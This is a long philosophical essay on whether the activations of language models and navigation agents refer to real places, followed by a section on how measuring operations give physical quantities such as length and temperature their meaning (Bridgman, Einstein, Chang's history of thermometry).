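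Even if the argument succeeds, it concerns the words a model produces, while the claim about maps concerns activations. A printed railway timetable contains the word "Lyon", which refers to Lyon, but nothing in the timetable represents where the city is. Inherited reference could still determine which city an activation is about. If "Lyon" in a prompt already refers to the French city, then a position that the model's later layers attach to that name can be right or wrong about that city, just as Luke's belief was wrong about Peano.

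### What the activation carries information about

Coelho Mollo and Millière look for a connection in the activations themselves. They start from Stevan Harnad's symbol grounding problem, which Harnad illustrated in 1990 with someone who tries to learn Chinese using only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads only to more symbols. A network that turns lists of numbers into other lists of numbers seems to be in the same position, so they call this the *vector grounding problem*.

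They warn that researchers use "grounding" for several different things. A system can link the word "dog" to pictures of dogs, to related words, to entries in a database, or to an understanding shared with another speaker. Each of these links connects one representation to another and leaves open what makes either of them about dogs. The problem is therefore *referential grounding*, the connection between a representation and the thing it represents. In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, Cojocariu (2026) agrees that this is the problem but holds that it remains unsolved.

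The simplest proposal is that a state represents whatever it carries information about. For Dretske, a state carries the information that something is so only if, given the state and suitable background conditions, the probability that it is so is 1. Suppose that a pattern of activation occurs only when a model has received the name "Lyon", and that of every 100 texts that produce this pattern, 98 are about the French city and two are about the town in Mississippi. Given the pattern, the probability that the text contains the name is 1, but the probability that the text is about the French city is 0.98. By Dretske's standard, the pattern therefore carries information about the word, but not the information that the text is about the French city.

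Other philosophers say a state carries information about something if it merely makes that thing more probable. By this standard, the pattern carries information about the word, the city, the Rhône and possibly French cooking. The word will still have the strongest connection, since the activations can't contain more information about the city than the text does.

A similar problem arises for place cells in rats. A place cell responds to a corner of a box through light, touch and smell, so its activity might be about those sensations rather than the corner. One way to address this is to look for what the different causes of its activity have in common. If the cell responds in the same corner with the lights on and off, the corner explains its activity better than any single sensation does. One could test a language model similarly by replacing "Lyon" with "Lugdunum", its Roman name, or with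 "the city where the Rhône meets the Saône". If all three led to the same position in the activations and the model used it in the same way, the activation would not be about the word "Lyon", though it might still be about a wider pattern in text that includes all three phrases.

The standard difficulty for informational accounts is explaining error. Suppose a place cell usually fires in the north corner, but one evening, in dim light, it fires in the south corner. We would like to say it wrongly indicated north. But its activity also matches a longer condition, "in the north corner, or in the south corner in dim light", and by that standard the firing was correct. We can remove any apparent error this way, by adding the case to what the state represents. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

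Dretske's solution was that a state represents whatever it carried information about at the end of a learning period. If something else triggers it later, the state misrepresents. So if the cell's activity carried information about the north corner by the end of learning, its later activity in the south corner is an error. For a language model, the obvious learning period is training, but during training the pattern occurred with texts about Lyon, so this solution doesn't determine whether the pattern represents the city or the texts.

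Jerry Fodor proposed a different test. Zebras cause thoughts of zebras, and so do cleverly painted mules, but the mules do so only because zebras do, so the thought is about zebras. This test can explain why a pattern for the French Lyon would be wrong in a text about Mississippi, if the text triggers the pattern only because the pattern is already connected with the French city. But the test seems to favour the word over the city as what the pattern is about. The city is connected with the pattern only because the word is, and the word would still produce the pattern if the city turned out to be fictional.

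### What training selected it for

Another group of theories, known as *teleosemantic*, adds a purpose. Karen Neander uses the example of toads, whose brains have states that respond to small, dark, moving things. Natural selection preserved these states because they helped toads catch more flies. On Neander's view, the states now have the *function* of responding to such things, and they misrepresent when they respond to anything else. Ruth Millikan had earlier developed a theory of content based on functions, and Nicholas Shea allows that learning, as well as evolution, can create functions.

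The difficulty is that one history can support several functions. When a toad snaps at a small dark pellet rolled past it, its visual state is accurate if the function is to detect small, dark, moving things, but mistaken if the function is to detect food. Detecting small, dark, moving things helped toads because it let them detect food, so their history doesn't obviously favour either function.

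Training a network resembles natural selection because it keeps settings that reduce error. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that mutations are random whereas training moves the settings in a chosen direction, but they don't think this matters, because both processes provide a standard for success. As with the toad, though, it can be unclear what an activation's function is. Suppose an old gazetteer put a French village a hundred kilometres too far north and every later text copied the mistake. A model trained on those texts would learn the wrong position. Its activation would misrepresent the village if its function is to indicate where the village is, but would be working as it should if its function is to help predict text.

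Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that predicting the next token gives an activation a function that concerns only language, but they think later training can give it another function. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank a model's answers by criteria such as honesty and harmlessness, and a second network learns to predict the rankings. Further training then pushes the model towards answers that the second network scores highly. Because truth is one of the criteria, they argue, success now depends on how things are in the world, and a false answer fails the standard that shaped the model.

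This is the most developed case for saying that a text-only model can refer to places, but it has two gaps. The first is that the raters' judgement determines how the model's settings change, and raters who consulted the old gazetteer would reward the wrong position for the village. Defenders can reply that the raters' task was to reward truth and that they failed at it, much as a toad's eyes can fail. The second gap is harder to close. The argument requires that the further training preserved the activation *because* it carries information about location, but Gurnee and Tegmark found their map in versions of Llama-2 trained only to predict text, so feedback can't have given that map its content.

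Coelho Mollo and Millière, who wrote *The Vector Grounding Problem*, suggest more tentatively in a later blog post that prediction alone may be enough in narrow domains such as board games, where tracking the board is a good way to predict the next move. They also stress that the account doesn't require a camera or a body. This can be seen in a thought experiment where an implant records everything a person perceives and does, and a network is trained to continue such recordings. The network would handle sights and sounds as easily as language models handle words, but it would still learn only from records of other people's interactions with the world. Recent robot models whose training rewards actions for their effects are different, because the internal states that survive training are ones that helped produce those effects.

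One commenter on the post, Wojciech Kryszak, objected that people also tune ordinary temperature controllers until they work well. If selection for success is enough for representation, such a controller's internal states would seem to represent temperature. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept this, since they say that having content doesn't require a mind or understanding. But then reference is a much more modest achievement than people usually suppose when they hear that a model has a map of the world.

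### Finding the way by bumping into walls

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) studied networks with a closer connection to the places they might represent. Each network controlled a simulated cylinder, 20 centimetres wide, that could move forward 25 centimetres, turn ten degrees left or right, or stop. The cylinder moved through virtual copies of real houses. Training rewarded the network for making progress towards a given point, such as five metres north and two metres west of the start, and for reaching it.

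The agents had no vision or touch. At each step they received only the goal and their own position and heading relative to the start, which the simulator worked out by adding up their movements. They could detect a wall only when they tried to move forward and their position didn't change as it should have. The agents had only an LSTM, whose memory of 3,072 numbers was reset at the start of each episode.

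The blind agents reached the goal 95.1% of the time in houses they had never been in. Wijmans and colleagues also scored the efficiency of each route by dividing the length of the shortest path by the length of the path taken, counting failures as zero. The agents averaged 62.9%, compared with 46% for a simple rule of heading for the goal and following any wall in the way, even with a hint about which way to turn at each wall. Agents without memory almost never reached the goal, and performance kept improving until the memory covered about a thousand steps.

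The researchers then trained a separate network, a decoder, to draw a floor plan from an agent's final memory, marking which areas were free to walk through. They measured overlap with the true plan by dividing the area marked as free in both plans by the area marked as free in either. The average was 32.5%, compared with 12.5% for the memory of an untrained agent that had been moved along the same path. Some plans correctly included walls that the agent had never touched, such as the other side of a corridor when it had followed one side. Wijmans and colleagues acknowledge that drawing these walls also takes knowledge of how houses are usually laid out, which the decoder could have learned in its own training.

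The transplant experiment is more informative. After an agent reached its goal, the researchers copied its final memory into a second agent with the same starting point and goal. The second agent had learned to use such memories in other houses. Its routes scored 85.0%, because it cut out the detours and wall-following of the first agent's trip. It did equally well travelling from the goal back to the start, so the memory was more than a list of moves to repeat.

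The memory accounts for a little over half of the improvement from 62.9% to 85.0%. Second agents that started with an empty memory, or with one from an untrained agent, scored roughly 72%, about 13 points lower than those with the real memory. The result also depends on the second agents having been trained to interpret the memory. It shows that the memory held the layout in a form a similar network could use, but not that the first agent used it in the same way.

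These agents fit teleosemantic theories well. Training rewarded them for reaching a destination, so it favoured states that carried information about walls and distances because that information helped. An agent whose memory leads it into a wall has made an error by the standard that shaped it. It is less clear whether the memory is about the simulated house or the real house that was scanned to make it. If the owners knocked down a wall after the scan, the memory would still be right about the simulated house but wrong about the real one. The simulated house is the better candidate, because the agent interacted only with the simulator, which produced its inputs and rewards.

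Learning to navigate doesn't always produce a map. When Wijmans and colleagues trained an agent in a single house with fixed coordinates, it memorised routes and failed completely in new houses. They also found no conclusive evidence of floor plans in the memories of agents with a depth camera, perhaps because those agents could solve the task without a floor plan.

### Rats in a box

Place cells work together with *grid cells*, each active at many points in a regular pattern across the floor. Richmond's *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?* describes the usual explanation, in which the brain tracks how far the animal has moved in each direction and uses this to update its location. A rat has to do this calculation itself, while the blind agents receive the result as an input.

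Even in an animal's brain, a correlation between a cell's firing and a location does not settle what the cell represents. Neuroscientists have disputed whether place cells represent where the animal is or where it intends to go. The two are often correlated, so researchers have to separate them by experiment.

Stimulating place cells provides evidence about how the brain uses their activity. *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior* (Robinson et al., 2020) describes an experiment on mice in a virtual environment. The researchers identified place cells that responded at locations that mattered for a memory task, then activated small groups of them with light, which was enough to bias the mice's behaviour. This resembles flipping a disc in Othello-GPT, and it creates a plausible case of misrepresentation, in which cells for one location are active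 while the animal is at another and its behaviour changes as a result. The experiment doesn't settle exactly what the cells represent, because a signal that means "this is the rewarded place" could affect behaviour in the same way as one that means "act as you would for a reward".

Theories based on selection also face a puzzle about how a cell can represent the north corner of a particular laboratory box. Evolution can't have selected the cell for indicating that corner, because no ancestor of the rat was ever in the box. Similarly, training didn't select a blind agent's memory of a house it enters for the first time. The best reply is that selection acts on the mechanism that makes the map. Its function is to map whatever surroundings the animal is in, and the box currently affecting the rat's senses determines what this map is about.

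That reply doesn't work in the same form for Lyon, because a language model isn't in Lyon when it processes the name. Something else has to pick out the place, and the most promising candidate is the history of the name. A defender of the claim that the model's map refers to real places would then need both Mandelkern and Linzen's account, to connect the name to the city, and a function acquired in training, to make the stored position right or wrong depending on where the city is.

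### Correspondence that the system exploits

On structural accounts, a set of states represents a domain because the two share a structure. Newman's objection shows that shared structure is not enough, so philosophers such as Shea also require the system to *exploit* the match, meaning that it succeeds because the relations among its states correspond to relations in the domain. The second blind agent seems to do this when it takes a shortcut across floor that the first agent never crossed. No stored sequence of moves contains that route, so the agent must have derived it from how the remembered places are related.

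Requiring that a correspondence be exploited rules out the many that make no difference to behaviour, but some ambiguity remains. If two houses have the same floor plan, a memory of one fits the other and would guide an agent through it just as well. A memory that puts a doorway in the wrong place also matches some other possible house exactly, so we can call it wrong only if something other than its structure determines which house it is about.

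Patel and Pavlick (2022) gave GPT-3, a model trained only on text, small grids of zeros containing a single 1, with a few examples of how to describe where the 1 was. GPT-3 could then name directions that the examples had left out. It also coped when the researchers rotated all the directions, so that the words no longer had their usual directions on the grid. The model had apparently learned from text how north, south, east and west relate to each other, and used the examples to work out which way each one pointed. Coelho Mollo and Millière take results like this to show that such structure helps with reference but isn't sufficient for it.

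Othello is an unusual case because there may be nothing for a representation of the board to refer to beyond roles in the game. Turning the board through 180 degrees leaves the starting position looking the same, swaps C5 with F4, and turns every legal game into another legal game. Othello-GPT began with random vectors for the squares, so game records with the squares renamed in this way would have trained an equivalent network. People could also play with red and blue lockers instead of discs. Neither change seems to leave out any fact about Othello, because a position is whatever has the right role under the rules. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest something similar for words like "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in their role in reasoning. But the board is a poor guide to how a representation could refer to Lyon, because a town on another planet that had Lyon's role in every relation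 on the map would not be Lyon.

The next table shows what would count as an error in each case. In the first account, which Dretske proposed, a state's content is what it carried information about during learning.

| Case | Information during learning | Function from selection or training | Exploited correspondence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyon in a text-only model | The pattern for the French city occurs in a text about the Mississippi town | The stored position leads to a false answer, if training selected for accuracy, or to a poor prediction, if it selected for prediction | The model places Lyon nearer to Lille than to Grenoble and gets distances wrong |
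| Othello-GPT | The activation that went with a black disc on E5 occurs when the disc is white | A wrongly marked disc makes an illegal move probable | The marked squares don't fit the position that the moves produce |
| Blind agent | The units that signal a collision are active without one | The memory leads the agent into a wall or on a needless detour | The remembered layout has a doorway where the house has a wall |
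| Rat | The cell for the north corner fires in the south corner | The cell's activity makes the rat search in the wrong place | The order in which cells fire along a track differs from the order of the places |

The accounts can differ on whether a single event is an error. For example, a place cell firing in the wrong corner while the rat is asleep may count as an error on the informational account but not on any of the others.

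### Maps for action

All of these accounts treat a representation as something that can be accurate. In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) instead side with a pragmatist tradition that judges a world model by how useful it is to the system that has it. A hunting tiger needs to know where its prey is and how to act on that, and a more faithful picture might only slow it down. "Umwelt" is a biological term for the part of the world that a species can sense and act on. Bees see ultraviolet but not red, and on this view it is pointless to ask whether a bee's picture of a flower is more correct than ours.

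Bosch and colleagues argue against the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that all models will converge on the same representation of reality as they grow and see more data. They expect systems to agree only where they face similar demands. The blind agents fit this view, since their memories tend to drop excursions that didn't help them reach the goal. Coelho Mollo and Millière also allow that a network's training might give it contents that don't match human concepts at all. A direction labelled "latitude" might then stand for some mixture of climate, language and wealth that helps predict text.

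However, a representation can be useful without being accurate. A hare that runs from ten shadows for every fox does well, because a false alarm harms it much less than a missed fox. If a good representation is one that serves the animal, none of the ten alarms was a mistake. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe such animals as systematically misrepresenting predators, which allows us to say that the alarms were false but still worth having. Pragmatists can say this too if they consider what the alarm is for, but that brings them close to a theory based on functions.

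Richmond questions whether scientists need a theory of content. When researchers describe part of a brain as representing location, they can use the structure of space to model how the neurons interact. The description helps them decide what to measure and which parts of the model should correspond to which cells, whether or not the cells meet a philosopher's definition of representation. Much work on Othello-GPT fits this view. The labels "mine" and "yours" led researchers to a simple edit that worked, and they didn't need to decide what the activations referred to. But this view doesn't help determine whether a model that misplaces a village is wrong about the village or accurately represents what a mistaken gazetteer says.

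Inferentialists reject the search for a link between inner states and things. For the philosopher Robert Brandom, to mean something is to take part in a practice of giving and asking for reasons. Someone who says that Lyon is on the Rhône takes on a commitment, which others can challenge and which the speaker may have to defend or withdraw. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, applies this to language models and concludes that only the people in the conversation take part in the practice. They decide whether an output is correct and answer for its consequences. A false statement by the model is fluent text that nobody was entitled to rely on. No test of behaviour could show that a model takes part, because that depends on the speaker's standing among others rather than on an ability. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give machines such a standing.

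Inferentialism is more convincing as an account of assertion than as a theory of all representation. As a theory of all representation, it would exclude the rat, which gives no reasons for turning left. Yet the rat can be wrong about where it is, and that error can explain why it digs in the wrong corner. As an account of assertion, inferentialism conflicts directly with Mandelkern and Linzen's view, although both make membership of a community decisive. For Mandelkern and Linzen, a model may qualify by using words as the rest of us do, with the same history behind them. Fenoglio would also require that others be able to hold the model to what it says.

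## How do measuring operations give a physical quantity its meaning?

A physical theory states how quantities such as length, time and temperature depend on one another, but something has to connect those words with actual rods, clocks and flames. In *The logic of modern physics*, Bridgman (1927) proposed that the procedures for measuring a quantity alone make this connection. He wrote that a concept is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations", a view that became known as *operationalism*.

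Percy Bridgman, a Harvard experimenter who later won a Nobel Prize for his research on high pressures, reached pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him. Existing gauges broke down at those pressures, so he kept having to invent new ways of measuring before he could say what pressure he had produced. The philosopher Hasok Chang, in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Operationalism* (2009), traces Bridgman's philosophy partly to this problem.

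### Rods and light

To find the length of a house lot, you lay a measuring rod along it, mark where the rod ends, move the rod up to the mark and repeat. The length is the number of times you laid the rod. Even this simple procedure needs precautions, such as keeping the rod at a standard temperature.

For a large piece of land, a surveyor measures only one side of a triangle directly, then sights a distant point from both ends of that side and works out the distance from the angles. Suppose the measured side is 100 metres long and the lines of sight make angles of 90° and 84.3° with it. The point is 100 × tan 84.3°, or about 1,000 metres, from the right-angled corner. The surveyor hasn't laid a rod across that distance, and the calculation assumes that light travels in straight lines and that the triangle obeys Euclid's geometry. We can't check the distance to the Moon with a rod, but we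 can calculate it by timing a pulse of light there and back. If the round trip takes 2.56 seconds, then at 300,000 kilometres per second the Moon is 384,000 kilometres away.

Bridgman held that, strictly speaking, different operations define different concepts. He distinguished "tactual" length, which we measure with rods, from "optical" length, which we measure with light, and thought that each should have its own name. He accepted the single word "length" for convenience, as long as the results agreed within experimental error wherever both procedures were possible. But more precise measurements might reveal a difference, so he wanted physicists to remember the "joints" where one procedure takes over from another.

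Very small lengths troubled Bridgman more. Physicists had calculated the electron's diameter from the equations of electricity and magnetism, but it was an open question whether those equations held at that scale. Testing them there would require measuring lengths independently, and the only lengths available came from the equations. Bridgman concluded that the question had no meaning. He said the same about a question from the mathematician William Clifford, who had asked whether everything might be changing size together as the solar system moves through space. Measuring rods would change too, so no operation could answer it.

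### Einstein's two clocks

Bridgman took his approach from special relativity. Earlier physicists had assumed that any two events, however far apart, either happen at the same moment or don't. Einstein (1905), in *On the Electrodynamics of Moving Bodies*, asked how anyone could find out which was true.

Put a clock at A and an identical clock at B. People at each place can time the events around them, but this doesn't yet give them a common time. So send a flash of light from A when A's clock reads t_A. It reaches a mirror at B when B's clock reads t_B, and returns to A when A's clock reads t′_A. Einstein defined the clocks as synchronous if

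t_B − t_A = t′_A − t_B

If the light leaves at 0 seconds and returns at 2 seconds, B's clock must read 1 second when the light arrives there. The outward trip therefore takes as long as the return trip by definition. We can't first check this by timing the light one way, because that would require clocks we had already synchronised. Two distant events are simultaneous if synchronous clocks beside them show the same time.

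The definition has a surprising consequence for moving objects. Imagine a rod with A at its rear and B at its front, moving forwards at speed v, with clocks at both ends that agree with the clocks of stationary observers. As the stationary observers see it, the light has to chase the front of the rod on the way out, but the rear comes to meet it on the way back. If they measure the rod's length as r, and c is the speed of light, the two trips take

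r / (c − v) and r / (c + v)

If a rod one light-second long moves at half the speed of light, light takes 2 seconds to travel out along it and 0.67 seconds to travel back. Observers riding on the rod apply the same test and find that their clocks disagree. So observers on the rod and observers watching it move disagree about which events are simultaneous.

The length of a moving rod also depends on how it is measured. Someone riding on the rod can lay a ruler along it and will get l, its length at rest. Stationary observers can mark where the two ends are at one moment and measure the distance between the marks. If the rod moves at speed v, they get l√(1 − v²/c²), which is 0.87l at half the speed of light. Physicists had tacitly assumed that both operations would give the same result. Bridgman thought that if they had asked how one judges distant events to be simultaneous, they would have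 allowed for the possibility of Einstein's discovery before any experiment required it.

### Thermometers that agree only at the ends

To make a mercury thermometer, you mark where the mercury stands at the freezing and boiling points of water, label the marks 0 and 100, and divide the space between them into 100 equal parts. The boiling point was hard to mark because water doesn't always boil at the same temperature. *How scientists made temperature measurable* (Granados Mateo, 2026) describes how the Genevan natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking the air out of a flask of water, which then reached 112.2°C before it boiled explosively. Experimenters eventually found that the steam from boiling water, at standard pressure, gave a more reliable mark than the water itself.

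The equal parts raise a harder problem. The readings below come from *Inventing Temperature*, NYU lecture notes on Chang's 2004 book of the same name. Each row gives three thermometers' readings in the same conditions.

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

Whichever liquid we choose as the standard expands evenly on its own scale. Suppose the marks for 0 and 100 are 100 millimetres apart on both a mercury and an alcohol thermometer, and that when the mercury reads 50, the alcohol has risen 44 millimetres. If mercury is the standard, alcohol expands unevenly, by 0.88 millimetres per degree in the lower half of the scale and 1.12 in the upper half. If alcohol is the standard, mercury rises 50 millimetres over the first 44 degrees and 50 over the remaining 56, so mercury expands unevenly, by 1.14 millimetres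 per degree and then 0.89.

To find out which liquid expands evenly with temperature, we would have to compare its expansion with the true temperature. We can't observe temperature directly, so we infer it from the height of a column of liquid by a law, temperature = f(height). But we can't find the right f by experiment unless we already know both the heights and the temperatures. Chang calls this the *problem of nomic measurement* ("nomic" means "to do with laws").

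The physicist Ernst Mach argued in *Critique of the Concept of Temperature* that thermal states exist in nature, but temperature exists only through our definition, which could have been different. The phrase "equal differences in temperature" has no meaning until we choose a standard liquid. Mach called such a choice a principle of *coordination* because it pairs a theoretical quantity with a physical procedure.

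Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of physics, treated length similarly. We can't test the claim that a measuring rod keeps its length when we move it, because a force that stretched everything equally would be undetectable. Reichenbach therefore regarded the claim as a rule for using the phrase "equal length", neither true nor false. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains, he intended such rules to supplement a quantity's theoretical definition rather than replace it, so he avoided many of Bridgman's difficulties.

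The choice of thermometer liquid can't be purely conventional, though, because some liquids are plainly worse than others. Water shrinks slightly as it warms from 0°C to 4°C, so the reading on a water thermometer would fall over that range. To find a better reason for choosing a liquid, De Luc mixed equal amounts of water at the freezing and boiling points and argued that the mixture's temperature must be halfway between them. On his scale, where water boiled at 80, that meant 40. The mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol one 33.7 and the water one 19.2, so he chose mercury.

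But De Luc had assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at any temperature. John Dalton, using a different theory of heat, argued that such mixtures were hotter than De Luc thought, while René-Just Haüy's theory implied that they were colder. To decide between them by experiment, someone would have had to measure how much heat water takes up per degree, which requires a trustworthy thermometer.

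### Regnault's test and repeated correction

In the 1840s the French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault tested thermometers without relying on a theory of heat. He required only that thermometers of the same type agree with one another, a property he called *comparability*. An object can't have two temperatures at once, so if two thermometers of the same type give different readings for it, that type is unreliable.

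Mercury thermometers made of different glass failed to agree at high temperatures. When an air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer in crystal glass read 360.5°C and one in ordinary glass read 354°C, although all three agreed at 100°C. Air thermometers, which indicate temperature by the pressure of the air inside, agreed with each other much more closely. Regnault filled one with air about three-quarters as dense as the air in another, and their readings stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340°C.

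This doesn't prove that the pressure of air rises evenly with temperature. Suppose we relabelled every air thermometer by squaring its reading and dividing by 100. The marks for 0 and 100 would not change, 50 would become 25, and the thermometers would agree with one another about as well as before. Testing for comparability can therefore rule out a bad type of thermometer, but can't show that a type that passes gives the true temperature. If two types had passed but disagreed, Regnault would have needed some other reason to choose between them.

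Regnault also relied on mercury thermometers to build his air thermometers, because he needed the temperature of the air in the thin connecting tubes. NYU's notes on Chang give good reasons to accept this, although it looks like cheating. The tubes held so little air that an error there would barely affect the result, and mercury thermometers were reliable enough at moderate temperatures. Besides, he judged the air thermometers by whether their final readings agreed, regardless of how he had obtained them.

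Chang calls this kind of progress *epistemic iteration*. People begin with a standard they can't fully justify, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first. Thermometry started from the bodily sense of hot and cold, which was good enough to show that liquids generally rise in a tube when things get hotter. Now, if lukewarm water feels warm to a hand that has been in ice and cool to one that has been in hot water, we trust the thermometer over our hands.

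Low temperatures required the same approach, because a mercury thermometer stops working when the mercury freezes. In the eighteenth century Henry Cavendish estimated mercury's freezing point by assuming that it contracts regularly down to that point, which nobody had shown. In 1837 Claude Pouillet compared several instruments. According to NYU's notes, a thermocouple, which measures temperature by the electric current across a heated junction of two metals, put the freezing point at −40.5°C. Six alcohol thermometers came within half a degree of that, and Pouillet had checked the thermocouple against an air thermometer. None of these instruments could be shown to be accurate on its own, but they work on different principles, so they were unlikely to all be wrong by the same amount. The modern value is −38.8°C, so their agreement was a good but imperfect guide.

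William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then defined temperature without reference to any particular substance. He based his absolute scale on the theory of heat engines and revised it after James Joule's work on energy. The definition still had to be connected to real instruments, which Joule and Thomson did by experiment. *On a Practical Constant-Volume Air Thermometer* credits them with showing that Regnault's air thermometers agreed in practice with the absolute scale. Physicists had developed the theory of heat with the help of imperfect thermometers, and they could now use the theory to correct those thermometers. In Chang's view, the early standards are justified afterwards by the success of the corrections they made possible.

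### What critics said and what Bridgman conceded

If each operation defined its own concept, Regnault's results would give us a different concept of temperature for every kind of glass used in thermometers. Bridgman himself wondered whether, when you measure a moving street car, it matters how you jump onto it with your measuring stick. The philosopher Carl Hempel objected that concepts would multiply endlessly, defeating one of the main aims of science, a simple and unified account of nature.

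Bridgman could reply that he never denied that two procedures can measure the same quantity. He only wanted physicists to demonstrate that they do before relying on it. That is sensible advice, but if a quantity's meaning is nothing more than an operation, it's hard to see what physicists could demonstrate beyond the agreement of two sets of numbers. He gave a better answer elsewhere in the same book, where he held that a quantity such as the stress inside a solid is physically real because we can determine it by several distinct operations. On this view, the different operations are evidence for one quantity, although his official rule would treat each operation as defining a separate one.

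A different objection is that the meaning of a quantity goes beyond any procedure for measuring it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism*, Chang illustrates this with the potter Josiah Wedgwood, who measured the heat of his kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank. His scale started at red heat, where mercury thermometers no longer worked because the mercury vaporised. A strict operationalist should have called this a new quantity and stopped there. But Wedgwood's contemporaries wanted to know what his degrees meant in Fahrenheit, so he linked the two scales through the expansion of silver, which put his air-furnace at 21,877°F.

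The chemist John Daniell didn't believe Wedgwood's figures, which implied that silver melts at four and a half times the temperature of red heat. He pointed out that silver melts soon after it glows bright red, so its melting point could hardly be that much higher. He didn't need a better thermometer to argue this, because anyone who works with fire knows roughly how things heat up. A steady flame makes things steadily hotter, up to a point, and burning more fuel gives more heat. Chang thinks such practical knowledge connects the temperature of a kiln with the temperature of a room even when no single instrument covers both. This knowledge consists largely of operations other than measurement.

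More abstractly, the philosopher Donald Gillies pointed out that if a procedure defines a quantity, it makes no sense to ask whether the procedure measures that quantity correctly. By 1938 Bridgman had conceded that equating meanings with operations was "obviously going too far" when taken out of context. Some psychologists adopted a milder version of his idea. Edward Tolman, for instance, treated a rat's hunger as the time since its last meal because he needed something he could control in an experiment, but he didn't deny that hunger is a feeling.

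Measuring operations also depend on theory. X-ray measurements of the spacing between atoms rely on the wave theory of light. A surveyor who corrects the length of a metal rod for thermal expansion needs a thermometer, and reads the temperature from the length of a column of liquid. This circularity is usually harmless, because we can check one instrument against another that works on a different principle. To test whether mercury expands when heated, we could calibrate a mercury thermometer against a gas thermometer. But the dependence on theory means that a list of physical actions alone can't determine what a quantity is.

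Bridgman responded by broadening what he meant by an operation to include calculation, which he called a "paper-and-pencil" operation. He also accepted that theorists could use quantities with only an indirect link to experiment, such as the wave function in quantum mechanics, provided that the theory as a whole made contact with experiment somewhere. The physicist Henry Margenau objected that operationalism is trivial if calculations count as operations, and excludes too much if only laboratory procedures count. Bridgman never really resolved this dilemma. He told a symposium in 1953 that he had created a "Frankenstein" and that he abhorred the word "operationalism". Six years later he found it incomprehensible that he had once hoped to analyse our thinking so thoroughly that no new idea could surprise him.

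### Realism about quantities

Realists hold that objects have lengths and temperatures whether or not anyone measures them, and that measurement estimates these values. This easily explains why we speak of measurement errors, why newer instruments can be more accurate than older ones, and why different methods tend to agree. For a realist, at most one of the thermometers in the table can give the correct temperature halfway up the scale.

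Nobody can look up the true value of a quantity. We can only compare measurements with other measurements, which may all share a bias. The philosopher Paul Teller doubts that exact true values exist for the quantities physicists usually measure. The phrase "the speed of sound in air", for example, leaves out variations in the air's composition, temperature and pressure, and we would have to add endless detail to remove every such simplification. We can instead define accuracy as how narrow a range of values the evidence leaves reasonable, which doesn't assume that an exact true value exists.

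### What a scale leaves arbitrary

The *representational theory of measurement* asks why numbers are suitable for describing things at all. Its answer is that relations among numbers can mirror relations among objects. Take a collection of rods. Write a ≽ b if rod a reaches at least as far as rod b when they lie side by side, and a ∘ b for the two rods laid end to end. A scale φ assigns each rod a number so that

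a ≽ b exactly when φ(a) ≥ φ(b)

φ(a ∘ b) = φ(a) + φ(b)

These conditions fix the zero of length but leave the unit arbitrary. If φ meets them, so does 2.54φ, which gives centimetres if φ gives inches. But φ + 1 doesn't, because adding the numbers for two rods would count the extra 1 twice, while the number for the combined rod includes it only once.

Other scales leave more open, as the psychologist S. S. Stevens pointed out in 1946:

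| Scale | Example | What we can change | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Mohs hardness of minerals | Anything that preserves order | Order |
| Interval | Celsius | Unit and zero | Order, equality of differences |
| Ratio | Metres, kelvins | Unit | Order, equality of differences, ratios |

The ratio between two temperatures depends on the scale, so something at 60°C isn't twice as hot as something at 30°C. In Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 140 and 86, a ratio of 1.63, and in kelvins the ratio is 1.10. But the step from 0 to 30°C equals the step from 30 to 60°C on all three scales. In Fahrenheit, both steps are 54 degrees.

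According to the theory, the mercury and alcohol thermometers are equally good ordinal scales, because both put the readings in the table in the same order. They differ on which temperature differences are equal, and knowing which things are hotter than others cannot settle that. We need further relations among thermal states for the numbers to represent. R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey showed in 1964 how to obtain such relations without laying anything end to end. Temperature and pressure jointly affect the volume of a gas, so we can compare how far changes in one offset changes in the other. If the comparisons follow certain regular patterns, they yield additive scales for both.

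Real comparisons don't fit the mathematics exactly. Rod a may be indistinguishable from b, and b from c, yet a is visibly longer than c, so "indistinguishable" can't mean "equal". The theory also describes a finished scale and largely leaves out how an instrument produces a reading, which caused much of the difficulty with thermometers.

### Readings, results and models

Since the early 2000s, philosophers have studied how measurement works in practice, especially in the laboratories that maintain standards. *Model-based* accounts distinguish an instrument's reading from the result, which is a claim about the object measured. Suppose a steel rod is exactly one metre long at 20°C and fits along a wall ten times when both are at 30°C. The reading is 10. Steel expands by about 12 millionths of its length per degree, so the rod is now 1.00012 metres long and the wall measures 10.0012 metres.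 Someone who didn't allow for expansion would get a result of 10 metres from the same reading.

A reading has a definite meaning only given a model of how the object, the instrument and their surroundings interact. The model has to fit what else we know about the quantity, and its results should agree with those from other instruments and in other conditions. Both requirements are needed, because similar instruments may agree while all measuring something other than the intended quantity, and a result that fits what we know may still reflect a quirk of one instrument.

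This gives a more satisfying account of rods and light than Bridgman's. They can measure the same quantity by different operations if a single theory explains both procedures and the results agree after the corrections it requires. Even the unit of length now depends on that theory. The metre was once the length of a particular metal bar, but it is now defined by fixing the numerical value of the speed of light, which makes it the distance light travels in 1/299,792,458 of a second.

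## Is reading an activation like measuring a physical quantity?

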